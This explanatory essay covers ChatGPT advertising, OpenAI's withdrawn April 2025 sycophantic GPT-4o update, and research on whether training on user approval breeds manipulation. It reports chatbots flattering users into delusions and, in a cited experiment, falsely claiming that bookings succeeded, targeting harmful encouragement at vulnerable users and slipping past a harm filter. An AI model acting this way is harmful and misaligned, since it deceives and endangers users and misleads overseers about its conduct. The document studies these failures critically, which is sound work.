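OpenAI replied that it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list doesn't by itself cause an ad to appear. It did not say whether it scrambles raw addresses when advertisers upload them, as Meta does. Cox says a list must have more than 25,000 entries to be used for targeting. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* sets a stricter minimum of 25,000 matched users. That minimum still applies after an advertiser excludes people, so advertisers can't narrow a long list to a few individuals. They also can't see who matched, but they can multiply their bid by up to ten for people on a list.

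None of this gives advertisers access to anyone's chats. However, the help page's list of signals that OpenAI can use to show ads omits uploaded lists, though the page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" elsewhere. A user who read the list of signals carefully would still not learn that an ad might have appeared because a shop had uploaded their phone number.

*ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector* (Buchodi, 2026), a security researcher's test, found that code on advertisers' websites can send OpenAI details of the page a person is viewing, along with an identifier tied to their ChatGPT account. OpenAI could be using this data only to measure whether ads lead to sales, and the test doesn't show that it uses the data to choose ads.

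### Whether the principles will hold

OpenAI published five principles before the first ad appeared. Under the first four, advertising should support the company's mission, answers should stay independent of ads, conversations should stay private from advertisers, and users should have control. The fifth, "long-term value", includes promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. The marketing outlet Communicate reports that OpenAI ranks trust first, followed by value to users, value to advertisers, and revenue.

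Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, the month the tests began, and explained why in The New York Times. Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules but worried that later ones might not, because an advertising business would give the company strong incentives to override them. Hitzig pointed to Facebook, whose early promises about users' control over their data had eroded. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, and Hitzig argued that nobody yet understands how advertising based on what they said could manipulate them.

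OpenAI's own pages show that its approach to ads has changed since then. In January 2026, it planned to match ads to the current conversation. By the launch in February, it was also using past chats, and by August advertisers could use contact lists. OpenAI said in February that if several advertisers were eligible, it would show the most relevant ad first. According to its help page, it now considers both relevance and advertisers' bids when ranking ads. None of these changes breaks the five principles as OpenAI wrote them, and OpenAI described each change publicly. But they all benefit advertisers and happened within about eight months, so Hitzig's prediction looks reasonable so far, though it is far from proved.

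The promise about time spent also covers less than it seems to. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's August announcement. A company paid this way doesn't need long conversations. It gains when people bring more of their buying decisions to the chatbot. It could select for that while keeping every answer free of advertising and every session short.

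In defence of its ads, OpenAI reported in March that it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. These results are evidence against an obvious backlash, but only weak evidence against the harm that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, in which users stay confident because they haven't yet learned that anything is wrong.

There is also a good argument for having ads. When Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking ads in chatbots, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people and that free access gives people agency (quoted in AIChief's *OpenAI COO expect an evolving ad strategy*). If advertising pays for a better free chatbot, many people who can't afford a subscription will be better off, even if the company's incentives get somewhat worse.

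### Whether users can leave

Only about one ChatGPT user in twelve has a subscription to cancel. That share has risen from one in eighteen in early 2026, calculated from figures in CIOL's *ChatGPT passes 900 million weekly users as paid base grows*. Free users can also leave, at no financial cost.

Users still lose something when they leave. A new chatbot doesn't have the old one's memory of their job, health and family, so the longer someone has used ChatGPT, the more they have to explain again. A user who has kept a copy of their saved memories can solve this fairly easily, but attachment is harder to transfer. Heath recounts in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users missed the old model so much that the company quickly brought it back.

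That episode shows that users have some power over OpenAI, which they used to get GPT-4o back. Days earlier, OpenAI had written that the model had in some cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Many users wanted it anyway, and some of them no doubt had good reasons, such as preferring how it wrote.

The threat of users leaving restrains a company only if enough of them notice a bad change and go. If only a few do, a small rise in everyone else's use can hide the loss. Subscribers' loyalty is also hard to interpret. NE Herald's *OpenAI's Nick Turley on ChatGPT's explosive growth* reports that recent groups of subscribers have stayed as active as they were at the start, or become more so. They might do this because the product is useful or because it is hard to give up.

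Competition can reward restraint when customers can see it. Anthropic, for example, would hardly have spent Super Bowl money on commercials about a promise it thought nobody cared about. But competition may not reward restraint that looks to customers like a worse product. According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025), a summary of a leaked investor call, OpenAI's finance chief blamed content restrictions introduced that August for a fall in engagement, and the company planned to loosen them for adults from December. The digest is a thin source, but if it is right, OpenAI decided that some of its caution was losing it too much engagement.

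The clearest case came in December 2025, when Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to put ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation ahead of other projects. Advertising was one of the delayed projects, so competition briefly protected users from ads. But The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman's memo also called for "better use of user signals". Those signals include one-click ratings, which reflect what users like in the moment and had helped to make ChatGPT too agreeable that spring.

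Acemoglu and colleagues suggest helping new platforms enter the market if they can credibly commit to treating users' data differently. Such a commitment is hard to make credible. Customers can find out whether a chatbot shows ads by using it for a week, but they can't check how heavily a company trains on user approval, so they can't reward the company that does it less.

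## What happened when ChatGPT was tuned on what users liked?

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had won its A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people so heavily. The case is unusually informative about how a company selects a chatbot's manner because two detailed accounts exist. One is OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The other is a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

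### How the update reached users

The default model in ChatGPT that spring was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had given five major updates in a year, focused on its personality and helpfulness. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that measuring how often people used the product was controversial when it began in early 2023, because colleagues didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

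For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each trained in a slightly different way. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to a small number of users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

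HH then went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it comes across. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. It pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the team named the problem. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that the testers who felt something was "slightly" off were more concerned about tone and style. In both accounts, managers followed the good metrics despite the staff's misgivings.

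OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, and users immediately began posting its replies online. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

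By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What went wrong in training

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its post-mortem a few days later described a mechanism. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

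An invented example shows how this can happen. Say the primary signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer leads by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1.

Training makes the model franker when w is below one third and more flattering when w is above one third, even though the primary signal is the same in both cases.

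The example also shows why testing each change separately, as OpenAI did, may not help. If the ratings start with a weight of 10% and two changes each add 15 percentage points, either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead. With both changes, the weight reaches 40% and the flattering answer wins. The real update was more complicated, since it also included better memory and fresher data, and OpenAI gave no weights. But OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial individually and that the combination may have tipped the balance towards sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this happens broadly.

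The Wall Street Journal's reporting, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, suggests that user approval had shaped GPT-4o for much longer than the post-mortem implies by presenting it as a late addition to a sound training method. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

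Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily in this way hardly improved on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. They also increased daily users so much that someone who worked on the model called it a "'wow' bump". Engineers kept relying on these signals, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. If this account is right, withdrawing HH could solve only part of the problem, because earlier versions had also learned from users' approval.

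### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its published rules for its models prohibited it. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered what a malicious user might do with the model, and a model can be too nice to ordinary users and still pass all of them. The results of OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but it later judged that the tests weren't broad or deep enough.

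The A/B test couldn't fill this gap, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning people's approval, so their approval in the test confirmed that the training had worked but provided hardly any independent evidence that the answers were good. Testing more people would have made the result more precise without fixing this problem.

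Only the vibe check picked up the problem, and it produced an impression rather than a figure. OpenAI has since promised to give such impressions more weight and to block a launch over a model's behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly small. In July 2025, Georgetown Law pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged for independent verification of its fixes, and asked how the company had told people who received HH's replies that those replies might have fuelled their anger or validated their doubts.

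### After the rollback

The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

HH had been the default for only a few days, so it can't explain most of the harm that people later linked to ChatGPT. Altman and other leaders had begun getting strange emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died.

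Cases that journalists collect can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway, and OpenAI says the extent of ChatGPT's role is still unsettled. But the company would have had difficulty finding out at the time, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and it did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

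GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An audit cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) also found less overt praise. On a scale where 3 was the most intense, ChatGPT's average in long simulated conversations was 1.66 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with GPT-5.

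Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers. In October Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and users could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI had argued since April that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Choosing a personality gives users some control, but they choose by how a manner feels, just as they do when they give a thumbs-up, so someone being harmed by flattery may well pick the friendliest option.

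That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. OpenAI had used the same level of alarm for the sycophancy crisis in the spring, but this time the emergency was about growth. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT missed another of its targets, a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

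In his "code red" memo that December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", which meant returning to the kind of data behind HH. He believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on it. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, so that it can make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth and controls people had wanted, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only people who paid at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it again for every new chat. Roughly one user in eighteen was paying at the time, so 0.1% of all users would be nearly 2% of subscribers.

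A Wall Street Journal story carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima reports that officials also told staff in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain. Software developers can still use the model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### How sycophantic chatbots are now

In 2026, Klem and Peters tested four chatbots on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Other Reddit users had decided that the writer of each post was at fault. GPT-4o then judged whether each chatbot reply validated the writer, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's account of the situation. For a fourth measure, the chatbots judged another 1,000 conflicts, once from each side. A chatbot counted as sycophantic if it told both people that they had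 done nothing wrong.

The researchers gave the same posts to each chatbot's consumer app and to its API, which software developers use to connect to a model. The table shows the share of sycophantic results across all four measures.

| Chatbot | Consumer app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek (V4-Flash) | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 57.4% | 47.1% |

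In three of the four cases, ordinary users got more sycophantic answers than developers did. The system prompts and other features that companies add to their apps may be responsible, but the study can't show which of them matter. A review that Klem and Peters cite found that 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy had tested models mainly through APIs, so most published research may describe a less sycophantic product than the one people use.

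The percentages look alarming partly because they include a good deal of ordinary politeness. A gentle reply to someone who behaved badly isn't always a mistake, and a Reddit forum's moral judgements aren't authoritative. The fourth measure avoids much of this difficulty, because a chatbot that clears both sides of a conflict has contradicted itself. On that measure, ChatGPT's app was 24 percentage points worse than its API. DeepSeek's app did better than its API, clearing both sides in 43% of conflicts, compared with 82% for the API.

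OpenAI has since changed the default again. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant began replacing GPT-5.3 in May 2026 and draws on more of what ChatGPT knows about each user. That could make its answers more useful, but OpenAI had already seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

Chatbots in general have improved on one kind of sycophancy but worsened on another. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Older models often abandoned a correct answer when a user challenged it, a fault that has largely disappeared. But the tendency to praise whatever the user already prefers has grown stronger. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, also finds that whether a model holds its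 position under pressure varies with its generation.

Progress has been uneven across companies and measures. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's models, gave Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview nearly the same sycophancy score as Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.42 and 1.43), although scores on a difficult science test rose from 62% for the older model to 92% for the newer one.

One possible explanation for Queen and Zou's results is that a company can easily test whether a model abandoned a correct answer, but there is no correct answer for checking its praise of somebody's poem or plan. If so, a growing share of the remaining sycophancy will be the kind users can't detect.

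### Whether users won

The GPT-4o episode could be seen as reassuring. Users noticed the problem within hours, complained in public and got the update removed in a few days, much faster than a regulator could have acted. They objected even though the A/B test had predicted they would like the update.

The difference probably arose because each person in the test saw only their own chats. After the release, people could compare replies on X and Reddit and discover that ChatGPT was calling many other users geniuses too. Compliments that had been pleasant in private seemed ridiculous once people knew how widely they were given. By sharing examples, users reduced the company's informational advantage, at least for a change this large.

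But the people who complained were probably not the ones in most danger. Someone who finds the flattery absurd will post a screenshot of it. ChatGPT told a Toronto recruiter, described in Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that he had a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to contact the security agencies. Someone who believes this has no reason to complain about ChatGPT. They may well press thumbs-up and come back every day, and so would have looked like a satisfied customer in OpenAI's data.

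Later events support this less comfortable reading. The public outcry got rid of HH but left GG in place, and the crises continued through the spring and summer. When large numbers of users next put pressure on OpenAI, in August, they wanted GPT-4o back. Some of them had serious reasons. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Contented users are therefore not necessarily being harmed, and the company can't tell from their approval alone which ones are.

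Users did get the version rolled back, but it was so flattering that it had become a joke. OpenAI had released it even though the flattery was fairly obvious and its own testers had noticed it. Milder flattery would have given users much less to post about. Nobody has published rates of harm under HH, GG and GPT-5, so the effect of the rollback on the people most at risk is unknown.

### What the company intended

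Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI set out to deceive or manipulate users. The company's rules prohibited sycophancy, and the signal that caused trouble is a sensible one to use, since a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer. Engineers made many versions, users preferred one, and managers released it. This is much like the unintended exploitation by sellers that Hanson and Kysar described in 1999.

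The managers had received warnings from staff who objected to the heavy use of user signals and from the testers, who objected to HH. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 13 lawsuits that a California judge decided to consolidate in early 2026, users and families accuse OpenAI of harm connected with ChatGPT, and their lawyers argue that engagement came ahead of safety in GPT-4o.

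In April 2025, OpenAI could fairly say that it had misjudged how several changes would combine. By that autumn, it had seen what giving too much weight to users' approval could do, but it still set a growth target and called for better use of the same signals. This time it had new tests and safeguards, which may have been enough.

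## Does training on user approval produce manipulation?

Nobody at OpenAI meant ChatGPT to flatter people into false beliefs in April 2025. If manipulation requires intent, the episode was only an accident caused by the reward signal used in training. But if intent isn't required, a company could manipulate millions of people through a training process that none of its staff would describe as manipulative.

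### What would count as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion openly gives people reasons and leaves the choice to them. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, but they know what is happening and can explain afterwards why they gave in. Someone who has been manipulated doesn't fully understand why they acted as they did.

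On this account, manipulation can occur without lies or a bad outcome. Susser and colleagues imagine a martini lover who agrees that they shouldn't spend the evening drinking. Friends who know that this person worries about their weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person stays sober. This is manipulation even though it led to the better decision. Friends who openly tempt the person with martinis are not being manipulative, because the person can see what they are doing and resist.

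Other philosophers think manipulation can happen in the open, as in a blatant guilt trip. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who can't resist the guilt is coerced, while someone who could have resisted simply acted on a bad reason. This seems too simple, since people can notice a guilt trip and still give it more weight than they think it deserves. A chatbot's flattery is also hard to classify. Users can see the compliment, but they can't see that training favoured compliments because people reward them.

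A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), applies the same definition to information technology that targets and exploits people's vulnerabilities. The word "targets" suggests intent, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version of the definition that explicitly describes the influence as intentional. Carroll and colleagues are more interested in AI systems that manipulate people without their designers intending it. They describe four characteristics of manipulation and the problems with each, without settling on one definition.

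| Mark | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the system's reward in training | A system may have an incentive and never act on it |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it were planning for the effect | Researchers have no agreed test for this |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Almost nobody understands how these systems work, so nearly everything could count |
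| Harm | The person would have been better off without the influence | Someone has to judge which changes in a person are bad |

According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulation probably has to be covert, because influence that a person knows about and accepts is just persuasion. Intent is the most difficult criterion. Requiring it avoids calling a system manipulative for producing a harmful trick once by chance, but someone then has to decide whose intention matters. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the designers' intention, the purpose of the product and the user's intention as candidates, and suggests that foreseeable harm might be enough, as it is in negligence.

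Carroll and colleagues describe a middle position from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which a manipulator must have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it, but needn't be aware of any intent to manipulate. A company that trains on approval, learns that this misleads some users and carries on would fit that description fairly well, but one that had no reason to expect the problem would not.

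A model could also have intent in a weaker sense, whatever the company meant. Carroll and colleagues use the word for systems that reliably act on their incentives, and make no claim about whether such systems have minds. In this sense, a chatbot has something like an aim if it flatters because flattery earns approval, and would switch to something else if that earned more. This excludes a chatbot that picked up the habit from the novels and web pages it learned to predict, and flatters whether or not anyone rewards it.

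### When changing the person raises the score

Training on approval normally treats a person's preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when the AI can change those preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

In their main example, an AI can either leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. At first, Bob values each step at +10 if the AI leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. Once he believes in them, he values being shown more at +100 and being left alone at −100. The total score for each policy therefore depends on whether it is calculated using Bob's original values or the ones he has as a believer.

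| Who scores each step | Two steps, left alone | Two steps, conspiracies | Three steps, left alone | Three steps, conspiracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 20 | −200 | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 20 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 20 | 200 | 30 | 300 |

Suppose the AI has two steps and Bob scores each one as it happens. He hates the first conspiracy theory (−100) and enjoys the second (+100), so the total is 0 and the AI does better by leaving him alone. With a third step, showing him conspiracy theories scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30. If Bob scores everything at the end, the conspiracy theories score higher even with two steps, because his preferences have changed and he no longer hates the first one.

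Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary training on approval resembles scoring at the end. A rater judges an answer after reading all of it, when it has already affected what the rater believes. Flattery, an authoritative tone or a convenient omission can all raise the score. This can happen in a single reply, without a long relationship between the chatbot and the user.

Scoring everything by the person's original preferences causes a different problem. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the company recorded his preferences, the AI would keep him believing in them, and would persuade him again if he began to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants at the start, when the patient endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and keeps encouraging that thinking.

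Looking further ahead doesn't reliably help either. With clickbait, a longer view helps the user, since people who click on rubbish today trust the site less tomorrow. But a longer view also lets an AI gain from influence that works slowly. Carroll and colleagues analyse a simple class of cases where influence is irreversible and the influenced person gives higher average scores in the long run. They prove that an AI that scores each step as it happens will always influence the person in these cases if it looks far enough ahead. So replacing thumbs-up ratings with a measure of satisfaction over a year would remove some bad incentives but might add others.

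A second example has exactly the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once she has started exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more in future. Most people would say that the AI should probably nudge Diana and should leave Bob alone. But a company that sees only ratings can't tell whether its chatbot is improving people or corrupting them, however many ratings it collects.

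Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each one either rewards some objectionable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most careful objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would prefer to the AI doing nothing. This works well for Bob, but it leaves Diana without a personal trainer.

These are toy examples with invented numbers, so they show that the incentive can exist, but not how common or strong it is. An incentive may also have no effect if the behaviour that would exploit it never occurs during training.

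### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user approval produces manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. The researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

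They used four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in all:

- In therapy conversations, users said that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
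- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users chose the harmful option much more often.
- In political conversations, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user seemed to think, including extreme views.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in almost every case outside the advice conversations. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

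The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having most users reward good advice and only 2% approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify that 2% from the descriptions of their character and give them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the descriptions included hints that the vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without those hints.

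Such a small minority can matter if a chatbot can tell who belongs to it. Suppose a harmful reply gains *g* points of approval from each of the 2% of users who are vulnerable and loses *l* points from anyone else. A chatbot that can't tell users apart gains approval by giving everyone the harmful reply only if 0.02*g* is more than 0.98*l*, so *g* has to be over 49 times *l*. If it can identify the vulnerable users and give the reply only to them, it gains whenever *g* is above zero. Even with a rough cue that picks out 90% of the vulnerable users and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it gains by giving the reply to the people it flags whenever *g* is more than about half of *l*.

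The 98% would protect the 2% if everybody got the same chatbot, but personalisation removes that protection. Commercial chatbots now have many cues for personalising their responses, including memory entries about users' loneliness and health.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard. They mixed in standard safety training, which made little difference to the harmful behaviour even when it made up 75% of the training data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter was less likely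 to flag this, and a user would be less likely to notice it.

Standard tests missed much of the damage. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and any difference in scores disappeared when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety training improved the scores even where it hardly changed the behaviour. A language model that read the training conversations could spot the blatant cases, but only the company doing the training has access to them.

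When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This would look like self-deception in a person, but it is hard to interpret in a model because written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced the answer. Still, a company that tried to detect manipulation by searching the reasoning for bad motives would have found very few.

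### What simulation cannot show

The simulated users approved of harmful replies because the researchers had told them to. The experiment therefore shows what training on such feedback produces, but not how many real people give it. The advice conversations are especially artificial, since users who took the harmful option then had a good experience and rated the chatbot highly. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, but argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users behave this way.

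The training was also simpler than OpenAI's, in which other reward signals might outweigh the gain from misleading people. The experiment's safeguards partly imitated those signals and were tested on small models that are now over two years old. On the other hand, the training method was weak. With conversations of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further, so the experiment provides little evidence about manipulation that takes weeks.

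The three works that supply the four marks, the theory and the experiment are also not independent, because Micah Carroll is a lead author of all three. Williams and colleagues cite separate work by Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human evaluators' feedback could teach models to mislead those evaluators about factual and coding questions. This is some evidence that the effect isn't limited to simulated users, though the stakes in that study were much lower.

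### What people approve of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real use, used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic.

The researchers looked for disempowerment, which is a broader idea than manipulation. A conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these effects. The potential to distort beliefs is severe when, for example, a chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot. For value judgements, an example might be a user who relies on the chatbot to decide what is right, and for actions, a user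 who hands over decisions in many parts of life.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had taken an action at odds with their values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

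About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, the most common use. An assumed 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 severe cases at the rate for beliefs.

These rates are uncertain. The classifier came within one severity level of human judgements more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases involving beliefs. The rates also leave out some real cases, because an initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who act on bad advice often don't come back to say so.

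In cases involving beliefs, Claude mostly agreed too readily with what users already thought, and seldom made things up. Some users asked whether they were crazy to think people were following them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". In cases involving actions, Claude often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users sent unchanged. Some regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

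Much of this isn't manipulation in Susser and colleagues' sense. Users asked for verdicts and scripts, often repeatedly, and Claude supplied them. The influence was hidden only if a user looking for an independent opinion didn't realise that the chatbot tended to agree.

For training, users' ratings of such conversations matter most. Sharma and colleagues examined these ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, covering about a year up to late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

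The ratings also differed according to whether users had noticed a problem. Approval was above average where people appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had taken actions or made value judgements that weren't really their own. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers often identified bad actions from expressions of regret. But it is also what one would expect if users give low ratings when they discover a harm and high ratings when they don't. Training on these ratings would probably reduce the number of text messages users regret sending and increase the number of delusions the model confirms.

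Anthropic's preference models learn from more than raw thumbs-up data, however, so Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, such as a user asking to be told what to do, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. If the model favoured disempowering replies, their share of the selected answers would rise as the sets grew.

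The share of disempowering replies barely changed. The preference model didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for these replies, which is good news for Anthropic's method, but it didn't select against them either. A chatbot trained this way would therefore stay about as disempowering as it was before. However, the prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes treated near-identical answers differently.

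The ratings from real users have their own weaknesses. People choose whether to rate a conversation, and they rate it as a whole, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a franker reply. People who bring personal problems to Claude might be more generous than people who bring broken code, although Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain. They also found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among rated ones during 2025, especially from about June. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and a change in who left ratings could also explain it.

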